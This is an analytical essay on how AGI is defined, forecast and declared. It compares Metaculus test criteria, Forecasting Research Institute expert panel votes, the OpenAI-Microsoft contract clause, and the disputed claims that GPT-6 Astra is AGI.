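Somebody has to decide when test scores, staff surveys and records of corrections are good enough to say that AGI exists. A forecaster has to settle in advance who will decide and by what rule. Forecasters call this rule a resolution criterion. An election forecast can use the official count, while for AGI people have tried a fixed list of tests, a vote of experts and a contract between two companies.

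### Metaculus's lists of tests

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has two questions about AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. It must pass for human in a typed conversation with judges, work out what ambiguous sentences refer to, do well on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game.

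The harder question, about "general" AI, requires AI to pass tests that only some people could pass. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money forecasting site, describes one test as a two-hour conversation, with images and sound, in which judges try to identify the machine. The other tests are exam questions in many subjects, programming problems and using a robot to assemble a model car.

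None of these tests involves doing an actual job, so a system could pass all of them and still be unable to run a six-month project. A system that did every desk job at expert level could also fail the harder list because it couldn't control a robot arm well enough.

One system has to pass every test on a list, so the date depends on the hardest test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the hardest test on the easier list is the conversation test, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. The forecast for "weakly general" AI is therefore largely a forecast of when a system will pass that test. It also depends on somebody organising a serious test and on a company letting its model pose as a person.

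Even with these lists, a vote can decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* lets developers either demonstrate that their system passes the tests or make a "confident credible statement" that it would. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority. The official date is the day somebody first described the system in public, so forecasters could learn that the event happened a year ago.

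In autumn 2025, the Metaculus estimate for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed 23 August 2028. The estimate had moved ten months later in roughly nine months, although AI had improved a great deal. Forecasters may have been waiting for a test that nobody had staged, and they may also have come to think the test is harder.

Metaculus's estimate for general AI was September 2032 in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July. Manifold's market on the same criteria has given 2036. Part of the gap may be because Metaculus reports a median and Manifold an average. If nine forecasters say 2032 and a tenth says 2090, the median is 2032 but the average is almost 2038.

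### A panel that votes

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel itself would decide, using the Institute's strict definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits running costs. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

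The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the experts' other figures by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the three dates are medians of many people's answers and needn't match any one person's view.

The footnote in the Institute's post differs from the question both in setting the bar at top human performance and in describing the first year in which a system outperforms people. Panellists forecast the year in which their colleagues would agree that one had. That agreement could come years after the system, or before it if the panel were too easily impressed. The 2050 date most likely refers to the question in the main text, since it appears with the 80% chance of a vote.

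In the same survey, the Institute also asked for the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026, which allows a check on the panel's judgement. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon doubled every four months, Mythos's successors would reach eight hours in about half a year.

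This suggests that the experts were too cautious about software. Their AGI forecast could be too late for the same reason. But the definition also covers work such as negotiation and teaching, and fast progress on code is weak evidence of fast progress there.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

Survey design can affect results, as an earlier question from the Institute shows. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say at that point that each scenario best matched what had happened. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes.

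A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that this slow scenario was already close to AGI. Panellists had no option for a future with little progress, so the choices might have raised their expectations. A co-author of the report replied that asking for the "best match" meant the slow scenario also covered anything slower, that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

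Measuring the pull would require running a second version of the question. But the claim that the slow scenario was close to AGI has held up poorly, at least for programming. Three months after the post, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks. Those tasks are more neatly defined than freelance jobs, and they don't test progress on the household robots.

The critic's other objection was stronger. The Institute had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario. These figures can differ, just as a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give the candidate a 90% chance of winning. The report's author defended the use of probabilities, but by early December the Institute had changed the wording to the predicted share of panellists.

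The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that the share will pass 50%. The two surveys are still hard to compare because the scenarios limit an AI's cost to a professional's salary for the same time, while the AGI definition allows up to five times the cost of human labour.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI and Microsoft once had to agree on what AGI was because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over those rights. In 2024, The Information reported that a later, unpublished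 agreement set a profit threshold of about 100 billion dollars. According to that report, OpenAI's systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profit, so somebody would still have had to judge how much an unused system could earn.

On 28 October 2025, the companies announced a new procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on the verdict:

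- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, a term that Microsoft (2025) also published.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
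- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's business reduced the conflict, since Microsoft would have shared in OpenAI's gains. Of the three methods, this one gave the parties the strongest motive to examine the evidence, because each stood to lose from a wrong verdict. But outsiders could not have checked the panel's work, since they didn't know what definition the panel would use.

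In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, they replaced the terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft, up to a fixed total, would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

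OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since confirmed this in effect. According to a report in The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, journalists asked him in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Before OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in April, a declaration could have started a process that ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

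### What each forecast refers to

The clearest evidence that a question's wording changes the forecast dates is still the 69-year gap between the dates for all tasks and for all occupations in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The critic of the Institute's scenarios cited this gap to warn about survey questions. The report's author replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two questions mean the same thing. Respondents may picture a typical task when they read "tasks" and the last job to be automated when they read "all occupations".

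The form of the answer can also affect forecasts. In another Institute survey from 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The report attributes this gap to tiny probabilities being especially hard to estimate. Forecasts of AGI involve much larger probabilities, so the problem probably affects them less.

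Individual forecasts often don't define the event clearly. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long given a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with that forecast and thought it was too early to declare AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition doesn't specify a share of jobs or a price. "Minimal" presumably means the bottom of the human range, well below a 90th-percentile lawyer.

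| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests that most graduates find easy | August 2028 |
| Legg, September 2026 | "Minimal" AGI | 50% chance by 2028 |
| AI Futures Project's participants | AIs are better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including one with a robot | October 2032 |
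| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, given an 80% chance that it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations can be automated | 2116 |

One person could accept several of these dates without contradiction. She might expect a chatbot to pass the easier Metaculus list in 2028, a system with a robot to pass the harder one in 2032, and the panel to agree only in 2050, because AI matched mediators and animators last. Forecasts of nearly the same event are harder to reconcile. Machines that beat people at every cognitive task should also meet the Institute's definition if they are cheap enough and on sale, yet the dates are 20 years apart. People who take part in AI Futures Project's forecasts may expect faster progress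 than the Institute's experts.

### The claims about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, qualified his statement that "we're there" on AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as leaving it "up to the reader to decide". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". His claim is almost impossible to disprove because it spans three models and leaves the judgement to the reader.

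Much of the evidence came from demonstrations and test scores. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it looked for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI also said that Astra could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which US employers report wages. These are impressive uses of ordinary software, but a return based on one wage form is among the simplest work a tax preparer does, and a video can't show how often the system fails.

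Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

Huang had also made the claim before. Earlier in 2026, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that he considered AGI achieved because an AI agent might create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. By the app standard, AGI predates Astra, but he had given no reason to think AGI had arrived by any standard that includes building a company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, wrote that investors did not care. They may have already expected such a model, or may have given the word "AGI" no weight.

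The economic definition gives a more useful answer than either statement, because someone can check Astra against its parts.

| Requirement | Evidence about Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can buy it | OpenAI began selling it in September 2026 | Yes |
| It does the vast majority of non-physical work | It completed 50 of 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index | No, for the trades in the index |
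| It works at expert level | OpenAI's launch tables include no score on GDPval, its comparison with professionals | Not shown |
| It completes months-long projects | It reportedly manages tasks of about a working week in METR's tests | Not shown |

Under the Institute's wording, failure in one occupation is enough to make the claim false, so the Remote Labor Index result counts heavily against it. The charter's wording is easier to meet, because "most" could mean just over half. Astra's 21% is still far short of that, although the index leaves out most writing, which AI does well. A better harness might raise the score, as one did on ARC-AGI-3, but the score would have to more than double.

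Brockman's earlier standard was quite close to the economic one. R&D World quotes him as expecting AI to handle "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer", and as putting OpenAI 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. AGI Society lists OpenAI's result for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as 72.6%. That score is high, but Astra missed more than a quarter of the marks, so it doesn't yet meet that standard.

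The reports differ on which definition Brockman had in mind in September. The Next Web attributes the phrase "systems generally smarter than humans" to him and says it comes from OpenAI's charter, but the charter refers to economically valuable work. OpenAI has used both definitions.

### How critics replied

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, and such failures would count against a claim that Astra matches all human abilities. Under the economic definition, they would matter only if the same weakness spoiled its professional work, since a system could fail a child's puzzle and still prepare excellent contracts.

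Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in the same article that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI without a stable definition. She also criticised the charter for making economic value the threshold, which leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. Her objection applies to the word "AGI" but not to a narrower claim about work. Anyone who specifies the occupations, the standard of work and the cost can say that Astra falls short, whether or not they would call a system that succeeded intelligent.

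Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* answers that several of those tasks describe superintelligence, and that critics keep changing the standard. The second complaint is fair if somebody changes a test after a system passes it. Marcus and Brundage published theirs beforehand, so they didn't invent it to exclude Astra, though it may be too hard.

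Others think the event happened long ago. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who dates AGI to the first large language models because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. On that view generality is separate from skill, so even a barely articulate system can be general. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. He meant this as a limitation, but an employer who could buy expert work done faster might think it fits the economic definition exactly.

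OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" before the launch, while also saying it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age. Walsh agreed that it was a marketing term but thought it still mattered to a company that has to raise money.

### Fixed tests or expert judgement

Nobody can change a fixed list of criteria to suit current opinion, but a system can meet the criteria on a technicality. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model could pass every test but be unable to develop new abilities. A handful of traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. The market will resolve according to whether its author feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so it relies on one person's judgement, which the fixed list was meant to avoid.

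Experts can recognise a technicality and refuse to count it, but their standard can change. Musser describes it changing in both directions. Researchers used to redraw the line each time a machine crossed it, as with chess and Go, whereas companies now have reasons to say that the line has disappeared.

The result also depends on who sits on the panel. Suppose that 40 of 100 members think AGI exists and 60 don't. Twenty of the 60 leave, and 15 of the 20 people who replace them think it does. The panel now has 55 votes in favour, so the forecast event has happened even though no AI has changed.

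The Institute's panel has a written definition, which limits this drift but can't prevent it. No member can test a system in every occupation, so each has to decide how far to trust a few benchmarks, some company announcements and their own experience. Asking members to vote separately on each part of the definition would help, because readers could then tell a change of mind about cost from a change of mind about skill.

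The panel could also vote every year on the same old model. Suppose that 30% of members say in 2028 that the newest system is AGI, and 5% say so of GPT-5, and that in 2031 the figures are 55% and 25%. GPT-5 hasn't improved, so the members must have lowered their standard or learned more about it. Either way, the majority for the newest system in 2031 would be weaker evidence of progress than it looked.
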